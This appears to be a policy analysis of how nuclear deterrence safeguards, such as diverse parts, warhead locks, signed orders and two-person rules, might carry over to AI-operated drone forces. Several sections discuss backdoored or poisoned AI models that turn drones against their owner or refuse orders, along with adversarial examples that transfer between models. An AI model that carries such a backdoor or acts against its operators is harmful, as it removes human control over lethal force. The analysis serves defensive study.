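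Other games have involved both people and AI. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluated an AI system that played the enemy in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of playing in a Hoover Institution game about a crisis over Taiwan, written to illustrate how an AI-enabled defensive system could make a crisis spin out of control. An AI system that escalates a crisis is a different problem from one that may be working for the enemy. To study the second problem, researchers could repeat the 2023 game with a handout reporting that the team's own drones might be compromised, and see whether players ground them, trust them or do something else.

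## How much of a retaliatory force must still work

A nuclear force can lose most of its weapons and still deter, because a few surviving warheads can destroy cities. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an enemy's attack leaves each with a 1 percent chance of working. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 87 percent. In the crisis worked out earlier, any chance of retaliation above 10 percent was enough to deter, and eleven of these weapons would provide that.

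The calculation assumes that the weapons fail independently, so that one weapon's failure doesn't make another's more likely. This is roughly true of failures caused by worn parts, but not of failures caused by a flaw in software that the missiles share. If a single cause disabled either all 200 weapons or none of them, the chance of any retaliation would be 1 percent, the same as with one weapon. A large arsenal therefore protects against hacking only if its weapons fail for different reasons.

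### Why a few warheads may be enough

McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, wrote that political leaders would recognize a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their cities as a "catastrophic blunder". Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, looks for evidence of this attitude in American policy. American governments have paid for radiation detectors at foreign ports and borders, built missile defenses and invaded Iraq partly over a suspected nuclear program, all to reduce the risk of even one nuclear explosion. Boyd concludes that any country able to explode one nuclear bomb in an American city may be able to deter the United States.

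The inference is somewhat weak. Port detectors cost money, while backing down in a crisis might mean abandoning an ally. To avoid that, a leader might run a nuclear risk they would never accept in peacetime. Boyd considers this objection but finds it hard to believe that leaders would view the same explosion so differently.

Others have argued that a first strike could leave nothing to retaliate with. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that the United States had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces in a surprise attack. They put the chance of destroying all 20 of China's silo-based missiles at well above 95 percent. To have even a 95 percent chance of destroying 20 independent targets, an attacker needs about a 99.7 percent chance against each. China has since built many more silos, which makes a 95 percent chance of destroying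 them all harder to reach. Boyd adds that a country that had lost its missiles might still deliver a bomb later by other means, such as the smuggling routes that worry counterterrorism officials.

The losses a nuclear force can tolerate also depend on its purpose. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that because the United States does not aim to deter by targeting civilians, it needs an arsenal large enough to absorb an attack and still destroy its military targets. The 200 weapons in the example would be almost useless for that purpose, since on average only two would work. But they might still deter an enemy that feared for its capital.

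### How nuclear states keep failures separate

The United States divides its nuclear weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, the three "legs" of its triad. *The Determinants of Nuclear Force Structure* (Gartzke, Kaplow and Mehta, 2014) proposes a portfolio theory, in which nuclear states seek diverse capabilities much as an investor spreads money among different assets. Diversity helps because a method for finding submarines would not also enable an enemy to shoot down bombers.

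The Cato Institute (2013) argues that the triad grew out of competition between the military services and that the strategic arguments came afterwards. It estimated that a smaller arsenal carried entirely on submarines would save about $20 billion a year. But the triad's origins don't determine whether it is useful now, and a submarine-only force would lose the protection the other legs provide against a flaw peculiar to submarines. The Atlantic Council's *In defense of the US maintaining a balanced nuclear triad* argues that the balance of numbers and capabilities among the three legs matters too, and that upsetting it could invite a preemptive attack by nonnuclear means.

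Submarines and mobile missiles share no parts, but both survive by hiding. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, combined with space sensors, drones and hacked phones, is making it possible to track many kinds of moving targets. If that is right, one advance in tracking could endanger both weapons.

Nuclear states also try to keep communication channels separate. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) describes how orders can reach American missile crews by telephone, satellite or radio. Each launch control center normally controls about ten missiles, but can take over others in its squadron of 50 if another center fails. Despite these backups, one badly installed circuit card cut off a whole squadron in Wyoming in 2010.

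Older links provide a different kind of separation. Herb Lin, a member of NTI's study group, explains in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) that much of American NC3 has used fixed wiring between particular points. Many senior officers considered the cyber threat to it "fairly minimal". Lin attributes this more to the wiring than to the equipment's age, since even new components had been plugged into the old layout. A submarine on patrol has a similar advantage while out of contact, except against malware installed in port.

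### What one shared flaw does to three legs

Suppose each leg of a triad has a 10 percent chance of being disabled. If the legs fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Adding a 5 percent chance of a flaw that disables all three at once raises the chance of total failure to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, which is some 50 times higher.

| Change to the force | Chance that every leg fails |
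|---|---|
| Three legs, no shared flaw | 0.1 percent |
| Three legs, 5 percent chance of a shared flaw | 5.1 percent |
| As above, with each leg's own risk cut to 5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| As above, with a fourth leg instead | 5.0 percent |
| As above, with the shared risk cut to 2.5 percent instead | 2.6 percent |

When the legs share a flaw, making each one more reliable or adding another achieves almost nothing. CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* suggests that governments worried about hacking might acquire more kinds of delivery system or build a triad. On these figures, that would waste money unless the new weapons used different parts and command links from the existing ones.

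A 5 percent chance of total failure would not by itself undermine deterrence, but an enemy who planted the flaw knows that it exists. In the earlier crisis, a deliberate attack made sense only if the attacker was about 94 percent sure that its operation would work. With a shared flaw, the attacker needs that confidence in only one operation, whereas disabling three independent legs would require about 98 percent confidence in each of three operations.

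American nuclear weapons share parts. Verdon (2019), in *Status of the B61-12 Life Extension and W88 Alteration 370 Programs*, told Congress about a problem with commercial capacitors, small components that store electric charge, chosen for both a new version of the B61 bomb, which aircraft carry, and an upgrade of the W88 warhead, which submarines carry. The capacitors passed early tests and worked in every test of the complete weapons. About three years later, tests under harsh conditions showed that they might not last the required 20 to 30 years. Replacing them delayed both programs by around 20 months. It could cost as much as $850 million, according to Reif (2019) in *U.S. Bomb Programs Face Delays, Cost Hikes*.

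Nobody had tampered with the capacitors, and engineers caught the problem before the weapons entered service. Still, the case shows that an ordinary purchase can give two legs of the triad the same weakness, and that years of testing can miss it.

The U.S. Air Force and Navy deliberately share parts between their land-based and submarine-launched missiles to save money and time. The Air Force's *ICBM Fuze Modernization* (2018) describes a new fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, that uses the same radar module, thermal battery and path-length module as the Navy's. An earlier Air Force budget document estimated that the two fuzes would be 72 percent common. The same laboratory designs both, and the same Kansas City plant makes them. Hackers reportedly reached that plant's office computers in 2025. Inside Defense's *ICBM fuze modernization program reported Nunn-McCurdy breach last year*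 reports that a defective part later forced engineers to redesign several components of the Air Force fuze. It does not identify the part, so it is unclear whether the Navy used it too.

Commercial computer chips could spread the same flaw across more systems. Borja gives the example of Spectre, a weakness in the way processors carry out commands, which became public in 2018. Every chip then on the market was vulnerable, so nobody could simply buy a better one, and no software patch fixed the problem completely. This does not mean that Spectre affected nuclear missiles, but a weapon's designers could choose three different suppliers and still get the same flaw. GAO's 2018 audit did not name the weapons it covered, but Borja reports that the auditors confirmed they included nuclear systems.

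Command links are the hardest thing to separate because every leg of the triad needs orders. Admiral James Winnefeld, another member of NTI's group, called nuclear command and control the "fourth leg" and said the other three were useless without it. War on the Rocks reports that more than 150 NC3 systems need significant modernization or integration across the triad. In 2014 the head of Strategic Command described a shift from fixed wiring to a network that uses internet protocols. If the same network carries orders to all three legs, an attacker who gets into it may not need to study the missiles, submarines and bombers separately.

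Damage to shared command links may be temporary since, as Gartzke and Lindsay point out, the victim would work hard to restore them. A shared flaw inside the weapons could be worse, because restoring communications would not repair it.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer therefore prioritize avoiding failures that could compromise several platforms, and recommend using different components and suppliers and keeping nondigital equipment in use. Lin suggests a completely independent backup that would perform only nuclear command's few essential functions. It could leave out, for example, the ability to send a bomber new targets in flight. Lin expects resistance because users nearly always want more functions. Each function adds complexity that an attacker can exploit.

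### Why an AI force may tolerate less

Whether this tolerance for losses carries over to an AI-operated force depends partly on how the force is meant to deter. Long distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gains, from deterrence by denial, which makes the attack likely to fail. A few nuclear warheads can inflict that punishment, but a force that has to hold a strait or stop an invasion deters by denial and needs much of its strength to do so. The comparison that follows is inferred from the nuclear case, and its figures are invented.

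A hypothetical retaliatory force has 200 drones in five squadrons of 40, and each squadron has a 10 percent chance of being disabled. One working squadron may be enough if the drones carry nuclear weapons, but the owner might need four if they carry conventional weapons.

| | Mission fails if one squadron is enough | Mission fails if four are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squadrons fail independently | 0.001 percent | 8 percent |
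| With an added 5 percent chance of a flaw in all five | 5 percent | 13 percent |

The conventional force is vulnerable even without a shared flaw, because it fails whenever an enemy disables two squadrons. An enemy can therefore gain a lot from partial access, such as a backdoor in one contractor's drones. The same access would be almost useless against the nuclear force, because nearly all of that force's risk of failure comes from the shared flaw.

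Partial access is even more valuable if the enemy can use compromised drones against their owner. Suppose the enemy has 150 drones of its own. If it disables one squadron of 40, the owner still outnumbers it 160 to 150. If it takes control of that squadron instead, it outnumbers the owner 190 to 160, even though the owner's other four squadrons still work as intended.

Some conventional forces would fall in between. A country might threaten to punish an attacker by hitting power stations and refineries, and a third of the country's drones might do enough damage to deter. But a conventional drone does far less damage than a nuclear warhead, so the country would still need many to get through.

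An AI-operated nuclear force keeps the old tolerance for failures only if its launch systems fail independently. If all 200 weapons in the opening example depended on copies of one model, a backdoor in that model could cut the chance of retaliation from 87 percent to 1 percent.

The owner of a nuclear force has a fairly easy remedy, however, because sending a missile to fixed coordinates does not require a learning model. If the owner kept just ten weapons on simple, separate systems, each with a 20 percent chance of working after an attack, the chance that at least one worked would be about 89 percent, whatever happened to the AI. A conventional force could not fall back on ten simple drones in the same way.

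### How alike are different AI models?

Armed forces could come to rely on one model without intending to. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that developers can adapt "foundation models" to many purposes, including military ones. Several contractors might therefore sell products with different names that are built on the same model. A single model can already matter a great deal in a war. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Claude helped generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

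Buying models from rival companies offers only limited protection against shared flaws. *AI in Government* points out that the leading models use variations of the same architecture and train on overlapping internet data, so a flaw might appear in several laboratories' models at once.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of the agreement may reflect the questions. But if better models make more similar mistakes, a military that always buys the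 best ones available may be giving up diversity without noticing.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern, averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

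If three equally accurate forecasters have independent errors, averaging their answers reduces the typical error by about 42 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging reduces the typical error by only 8 percent. The three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, however differently they think. The human figure comes from earlier research and may not be a fair comparison if those people answered easier or harder questions. GPT-4o is also an old model, though the 2025 study gives no reason to expect newer, more accurate models to be less alike.

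*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. An example designed to fool one model often fools another, and the more structure the two models share, the more likely this is. In the worst cases, the second model got every such example wrong. Using different models gave some protection, but their failures were far from independent. An enemy that could not obtain a country's military model might therefore practice its attacks on a similar commercial one.

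None of these studies tests whether independently built models would pick up the same planted backdoor. Shared errors make that more plausible, but how the backdoor gets in probably matters more. A disloyal employee can corrupt only their own company's models, while someone who publishes poisoned web pages might reach every company that collects them. Using several suppliers should therefore protect a military fairly well against a disloyal employee but much less well against poisoned pages.

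### Replacing a model or building several

An owner may be able to correct a flaw in an AI model much faster than one in a warhead. The capacitor problem took around 20 months to fix. If a serious flaw disabled the force once every ten years, 20-month repairs would leave it unusable 17 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for 20-day repairs. On this argument, an AI-operated force could tolerate a shared flaw that would be unacceptable in a missile.

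That holds only for flaws the owner has found. A backdoor that nobody notices does its damage in the first hours of a war, when there may be no time to replace anything. Even after finding one, the owner needs a working replacement without the same flaw. An earlier version may contain the same backdoor, and retraining on the same data could bring it back. The owner also has to get the new software to every weapon, including any drone that is out of contact.

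Fast replacement therefore requires a second model that the owner has already tested and connected to its weapons, which means paying for two models in peacetime. In March 2026 the Pentagon began phasing out Anthropic's models after a disagreement over acceptable uses, according to *Margin of Safety 48*, an investment firm's blog post (Park and Shih, 2026). The episode shows that a government can quickly decide to drop a model, but not how quickly the replacement can do the same work in a war.

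Building several models independently would address the shared flaw directly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have a range of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Models can therefore be diverse without losing accuracy, but ordinary training often fails to produce this diversity, so developers would have to aim for it. A military would probably need different base models, separately collected data, different chips and staff who worked on only one of the models. It would also need to test whether the finished models failed on the same inputs.

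It also matters whether the owner gives each of three such models a third of the force or puts all three in every unit and lets them vote. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends something like the second arrangement, arguing that a single system that combines several algorithms can do at least as well as using them separately, and often better. That argument concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, where nobody is trying to sabotage the algorithms. The next table applies the idea to sabotage, assuming that each model independently has a 10 percent chance of being compromised and that compromised models vote together.

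| Arrangement | Whole force compromised | More than half compromised | Some of it compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model everywhere | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Three models, each running a third | 0.1 percent | 2.8 percent | 27 percent |
| Three models voting in every unit | 2.8 percent | 2.8 percent | 2.8 percent |

Separate thirds work best for a nuclear deterrent that needs only a few working weapons, as long as locks on the warheads stop a compromised third from using them. Voting is better for a conventional force that could not withstand having a third of its drones turned against it. But voting puts the same three models and the same vote-counting software in every unit, so one flaw in that software would again expose the whole force. If there is a 5 percent chance that all three models share a backdoor, the 0.1 percent rises to 5.1 percent and the 2.8 percent to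 7.7 percent.

There are no good public estimates of what this would cost. Three independent models would need roughly three times the training and testing, both initially and at every retraining. Voting would also require each drone to carry enough computing power for three models. Lin similarly recommends running old and new NC3 components side by side for an extended period and comparing their outputs, and concedes that this would be costly and awkward. Torges lists avoiding a single shared vulnerability as one way to contain a compromise, but the American services chose common fuze parts because separate ones would have cost more. A small country may not have the choice, because it might be able to build only one good model or have to buy one from an ally.

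## Which nuclear safeguards would work for AI forces

Nuclear states also use codes, locks and rules to keep one intruder or a few insiders from misusing enormous force. Torges argues that military AI creates a structurally similar problem and sorts the nuclear safeguards into three kinds. The table adds examples to Torges's definitions.

| Kind of safeguard | Purpose | Nuclear examples |
|---|---|---|
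| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Launch codes, locks on warheads |
| Containment | One compromised node cannot misuse the whole force | Separate squadrons, different parts and suppliers |
| Soundness of command | Someone checks the order itself | Two-person rule, two kinds of sensor, more time to decide |

Most of these safeguards would help keep an AI-operated force from acting before its owner wants to use it, but they would do much less to ensure that it then carries out its orders correctly. The detailed comparisons below are inferences from the nuclear case, and their figures are invented.

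### Proving who sent an order

American launch crews accept an order if its codes match those on a sealed card. This stops an outsider who can get into the communications network but has not seen the card.

Drones would need cryptography to do the same job. The simplest method is to store one secret key at headquarters and in every drone, but an enemy who captured a drone and extracted the key could then give orders to all the others. Digital signatures avoid this because headquarters signs each order with a private key that never leaves the building, and the drones check the signature with a matching public key. A captured drone would contain only the public key, which can't be used to sign orders.

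A valid signature proves that headquarters sent the order and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the drone will carry it out. That limitation matters less for a nuclear missile, because the order names a plan prepared in advance and the missile flies to fixed coordinates. An AI model has to interpret its order. If the model contains a backdoor, the drone could check the signature correctly and still attack its own side.

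Signatures also work badly when AI systems break large orders into smaller ones. Suppose a president signs an order to suppress the air defenses in an area, and a lead drone turns it into instructions for 40 others. The president never saw those instructions, so they cannot carry the president's signature. Each drone can verify that the lead drone sent its instruction, but not that the instruction matches what the president wanted. Officers could instead sign a detailed plan with a list of permitted targets, and every drone would check its instructions against that plan. But this would make the force less adaptable, and adaptability is one of the main reasons for using AI.

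The same method can protect software updates. A drone that accepts only signed models would reject one that an intruder had altered in storage. It would still accept a model poisoned during training, because the developer would have signed it without knowing about the flaw.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

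The statement does not mention nuclear weapons and is not evidence that anyone can forge a nuclear order. It also does not specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. Codes on a sealed card stay secret because people guard the card, not because a mathematical problem is hard to solve. Nuclear messages also travel through encrypted electronic systems, but the exact methods those systems use are not public.

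The government wants military networks to switch quickly to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

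An enemy that records encrypted messages now and decrypts them in five years is mainly a threat to secrecy. It learns old secrets, and no later upgrade can prevent that. A forged signature works only while the drones still accept the old signature method, so an owner that switches methods in time is safe from forged orders. Equipment that nobody can update is the greater danger for authentication. If the signature check is built into a chip that can't be reprogrammed, the owner may have to replace the chip in every drone.

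Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so a rival might also find such a weakness and keep it secret. The victim's drones would then accept forged orders without raising an alarm, the kind of hidden compromise that worried Gartzke and Lindsay. An owner could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures on every order, each based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

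### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot arm until someone enters the right code, and on many models too many wrong guesses disable it. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept nuclear weapons at bases in Europe where allied troops or a rogue officer might have seized them. Order authentication would not have stopped them, because they could have tried to use a seized weapon without an order.

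A coded lock on each weapon may be the most useful nuclear safeguard for an AI-operated force. The lock can be a simple circuit with no machine learning, so engineers can inspect it with ordinary methods. Even if a backdoor activated in every drone at once, the weapons would stay locked until a genuine order released the codes.

To keep some protection after that, an owner could design a lock that opens only under narrow conditions. Many nuclear warheads contain sensors that prevent arming until the warhead has gone through the acceleration and other conditions of a real flight. A drone's lock could similarly open only inside a set area and for a few hours. A drone that turned back towards its own side then could not fire its weapons, though it could still crash into something. The lock would need reliable position data, and an enemy that spoofed satellite navigation might open it outside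 the set area or keep it shut inside.

A lock that disables a nuclear bomb after too many wrong codes would be dangerous in a drone. A thief has to be next to the bomb to enter a code, but drones might receive their codes by radio. An enemy could then broadcast wrong codes until the whole force had disabled itself.

### Limiting what one node can reach

The way nuclear forces are organized partly contains the damage from a compromise. A launch center normally controls about ten missiles, and a submarine crew can fire only the missiles on board. Limiting how many weapons each commander controls protects against a compromised commander, human or machine. Using different platforms and AI models limits how many weapons a single flaw can affect.

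An owner could cap how many weapons a node can release before it needs a new code. Suppose a force has 200 drones and each code releases 20. An intruder who took over the lead system after the first code could misuse only those 20. But if an enemy's first strike cut communications after one code had gone out, the retaliation would also be limited to 20 drones. That might be enough if they carried nuclear warheads, but far too few for the conventional force described earlier, which needed 160.

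White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, proposes that commanders set confidence thresholds and automatic circuit-breakers before a fight, since they will not have time to make each decision during it. A circuit-breaker could, for example, stop all attacks if more than a set number occurred within an hour. This would help against one of White's main worries, a crisis that escalates out of control because two sides' algorithms keep reacting to each other.

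A confidence threshold would protect less against tampering. Spoofed data can make a model both wrong and very confident, and a backdoor could make it output whatever confidence the attacker wanted. An enemy who learned what trips the circuit-breaker could also trip it to stop the owner's force.

Unlike missiles, drones can return after launch, so the owner could send a small group first and watch how it behaved before releasing the rest. This would catch a crude fault but not a backdoor designed to activate only in a large attack. The owner also could not recall a drone that was out of contact.

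### Two people, two models and two signatures

The two-person rule requires at least two people for every critical step with a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a traditional missile launch center, the two officers' keys were too far apart for one person to turn both. The rule mainly stops insiders, who may have valid codes and a good reason to be in the room.

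If one officer in 1,000 would misuse a weapon, about one in a million randomly chosen pairs would consist of two such officers. Two copies of an AI model would not give this protection. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model has a backdoor, there is the same chance that both copies have it. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) similarly argues that when commanders rely on the same models, they lose the differences in thinking that help people recognize what those models miss.

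Two independently built models would be a better pair, and a person working with a model might be better still, if the person understood what the model was doing. An officer can see a colleague reach for the wrong switch, but may not notice a small change in an attack plan for hundreds of drones.

The American two-person rule does not apply to the president. The doctrine that Shanahan quotes gives the president authority over nuclear operations without requiring a second person to agree. Officers can refuse a plainly unlawful order, but an attacker could corrupt a model's training so that it refuses orders too.

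Requiring a second official's signature would be more reliable, because a simple circuit in each drone could check for it. The obvious objection is that an enemy could block retaliation by killing either official. Suppose each official has an 80 percent chance of surviving an attack and a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Leaving successors aside, the results would be:

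| Who must sign | Chance that enough signers survive | Chance that corrupt signers can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 80 percent | 1 percent |
| Both of two officials | 64 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Any two of three | 90 percent | 0.03 percent |
| Any two of five | 99 percent | 0.1 percent |

On both counts, requiring any two of five officials to sign an order works better than relying on one. The officials would have to be in different places and hold their keys separately, because a single break-in that exposed all five keys would defeat the arrangement. Requiring two signatures also wouldn't stop a drone from ignoring a properly signed order.

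### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

American officers check that both satellites and radar show an attack before treating it as confirmed. Suppose each system gives one ten-minute false alarm a year, at a random time. A year has about 52,560 ten-minute periods, so both systems would give a false alarm in the same period only about once in 50,000 years. This estimate does not hold if an intruder can put false data on both sets of screens.

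AI could strengthen the check. Agahi suggests it could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and look for odd readings that indicate a faulty sensor. But if one model combines the satellite and radar data and officers see only its conclusion, a flaw in that model could make both systems appear to confirm an attack. Officers would also need to see each system's own reading.

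An AI-operated force may also have to respond to attacks that these sensors were not built to detect. Shaw and colleagues describe how Ukraine's security service struck five Russian air bases in June 2025 with drones launched from civilian trucks parked near the bases. One of the bases was 2,700 miles from Ukraine. Satellites that detect the heat of long-range missiles would not warn of such an attack.

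A government that planned to retaliate for this kind of attack, or for sabotage of its software, would have to choose other independent signs. It could require people at the scene to confirm physical damage, much as the Soviet Perimeter system required signs of a nuclear explosion. That confirmation would come after the attack, so the country would need a force that could survive it.

### More time to decide

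Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote that longer decision time might be the only way to compensate for the cyber threat to warning systems. In 2018 nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons were ready to launch within minutes.

NTI's study group debated an option called "decide under attack". The president would order retaliation at once, but it would take place perhaps ten hours later, and possibly only if someone had confirmed the attack and identified the attacker. Supporters argued that the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, while an enemy would still expect retaliation for a real attack.

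Critics in the group feared that presidents would give such an order too easily and that canceling it might fail. A leak could also provoke another country to strike first. If the president died during the delay, retaliation might go ahead without anyone adjusting it to the size of the actual attack. The group did not settle the question and asked for more study.

If the owner of an AI-operated force gave it a launch order with a ten-hour delay, the owner would be trusting suspect software to wait and then to obey any cancellation. It would be safer to keep the weapons locked and send the codes only after the ten hours had passed, so that the owner could cancel by not sending them. But this requires a leader and a communications link to survive the ten hours, which an order given in advance does not.

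Delay is practical only for some decisions. A government can take hours to decide whether to retaliate if enough of its force will survive, but a drone must dodge a missile immediately. Extra time also helps only if there is something to check. Officers can telephone a radar station about a strange warning, but waiting ten hours will not reveal a backdoor whose trigger has not occurred.

### What promises of human control leave out

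In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement rules out one danger, a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself. War on the Rocks argues that avoiding that danger does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch. A president who believes a false warning may still order a launch.

Shaw and colleagues started from a similar concern among NTI's scientific advisers, that having a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". Their 32 interviews gave more reasons for this concern but did not establish that all the experts shared it.

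IAPS likewise warns that AI advice could cause unintended escalation even where a human is formally in control. One reason is that the human may have too many decisions to review. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Petrov had only one alarm to consider and time to doubt it, and argues that someone who approves a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping them. In a 12-hour shift without breaks, that person would have about 43 seconds for each target.

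Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". For an AI-operated force, these might include a minimum time for each decision, direct access to sensor readings, and locks that open only with a code held by a person. Governments could write these safeguards into their own procedures, but rivals would have trouble verifying most of them.

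Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that people exercise most of their control over a system when they design it, and that human oversight cannot reliably make up for bad design. This is a good argument for careful design, but careful design is less reassuring if someone has tampered with the system, because the software may no longer do what its designers intended. The owner then needs a way to stop the force without relying on that software, such as a separate lock.

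### What governments did with the 2018 advice

The Chatham House and NTI studies both recommended more decision time and more varied equipment. The table lists their main recommendations and what has happened publicly since.

| Recommendation in 2018 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Give leaders more time to decide (both) | No known change; a president who wanted to fire before an attack landed would still have less than ten minutes |
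| Make more people responsible for decisions (Chatham House) | No known change in the president's sole authority |
| Keep analog or other nondigital equipment (both) | Most modernization programs sampled in 2020 were adding digital parts |
| Use different components and suppliers (NTI) | Mixed; new land-based and submarine missile fuzes share parts |
| Open talks with Russia and seek pledges not to attack NC3 (NTI) | NTI held unofficial talks with Russian experts; no known pledge |

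Unal and Lewis also proposed hotlines for cyber incidents, stress tests of equipment before governments buy it, and cybersecurity teams on submarine patrols. NTI wanted a list of experts the government could quickly call in to repair a compromised nuclear system. Such a list would be useful for an AI-operated force too, though the experts would need to know both the models and the weapons.

Some American measures match the advice in the two studies but came before both, so they cannot be a response to it. A defense act of December 2017 called for the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to jointly assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command every year. It also asked the Pentagon to plan a program to protect its most important weapons, including the nuclear deterrent.

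In NTI's *AI Is Moving into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), senior director Isabelle Williams called on every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new kind of fail-safe review that takes account of AI, including AI used in intelligence, targeting and other work outside nuclear command. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use.

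Williams argues that AI may undermine some assumptions behind earlier reviews. Reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment is central to decisions. Williams adds that developers of the most advanced models seldom know how nuclear forces operate, and many people who run those forces or set policy for them know little about such models.

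A similar review would be valuable for an AI-operated force, especially if independent experts could examine the training records and try to defeat the locks. But its results would go out of date quickly. If reviewers examined the force every five years and engineers retrained its models every month, the reviewers would see one version in 60. They might do better to concentrate on the locks, the signature checks and the procedure for approving updates, which change less often. A fail-safe review deals mainly with the "never" demand, so the owner would need to assess separately whether the force could still retaliate.

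### Which safeguards leaders will accept

Torges expects leaders to welcome containment and integrity of command, because these protect their control from hackers and misaligned systems. Leaders often resist checks on their own orders, and such checks usually need their agreement. For example, a president would lose no power if drones rejected forged orders, but would lose some if they also required a second official's signature.

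The response to the 2018 advice fits this prediction, since there has been no visible move to share the president's authority. Promises of human control are a partial exception, but they prevent a machine from replacing the leader and leave the leader's own power intact. For the same reason, AI Frontiers expects authoritarian rulers to keep launch decisions for themselves.

Torges may be too optimistic about containment, however. Containment protects leaders, but it costs money and makes a force slower. The American services have accepted shared parts to save money and time. Commanders can also resist a safeguard their leaders want. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said Strategic Air Command kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros into the 1970s so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

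Leaders might accept a check more readily if it also made retaliation more certain. Letting any two of five officials sign an order would do this, because the force could still act after the leader's death. A leader who feared a coup might refuse, since two officials could use the force without the leader's consent. Requiring the leader's signature in peacetime would help, but the drones would then need a reliable way to tell that the leader had died.

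### Why nuclear rules may be a poor model

Nuclear safeguards rely on the number of weapons being relatively small. Ten officers are on duty for each squadron of 50 American land-based missiles. At that ratio, a force of 100,000 drones would need 20,000 officers on duty at any time. An owner could let each officer supervise more drones, but the officer would then be less likely to notice one misbehaving.

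Nuclear rules are also designed for weapons that change slowly, while an AI-operated force would need frequent retraining. The owner could freeze a model for several years and test it thoroughly. That might be acceptable for a few nuclear drones with fixed targets, but a conventional force with outdated software could lose to an enemy that had studied it.

The rules also depend on screened and trained crews, who can question a strange order even if no rule covers the situation. Replacing the crew with software removes this protection, and adding a lock or a second signature restores it only for situations that someone anticipated.

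Even in nuclear forces, nobody knows how well the safeguards would work against a determined attack. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, but there have been several close calls, and luck may be part of the reason.

These objections are strongest for forces that fight every day. Officers who need hundreds of strikes approved in an afternoon will look for ways around a rule that delays each one. A retaliatory force is closer to the nuclear case because it could be fairly small and might never have to fight. Its owner could keep it separate from the drones used in ordinary operations and apply much stricter rules to it. But a force that never fights gives its owner little evidence that its software would work in a war.
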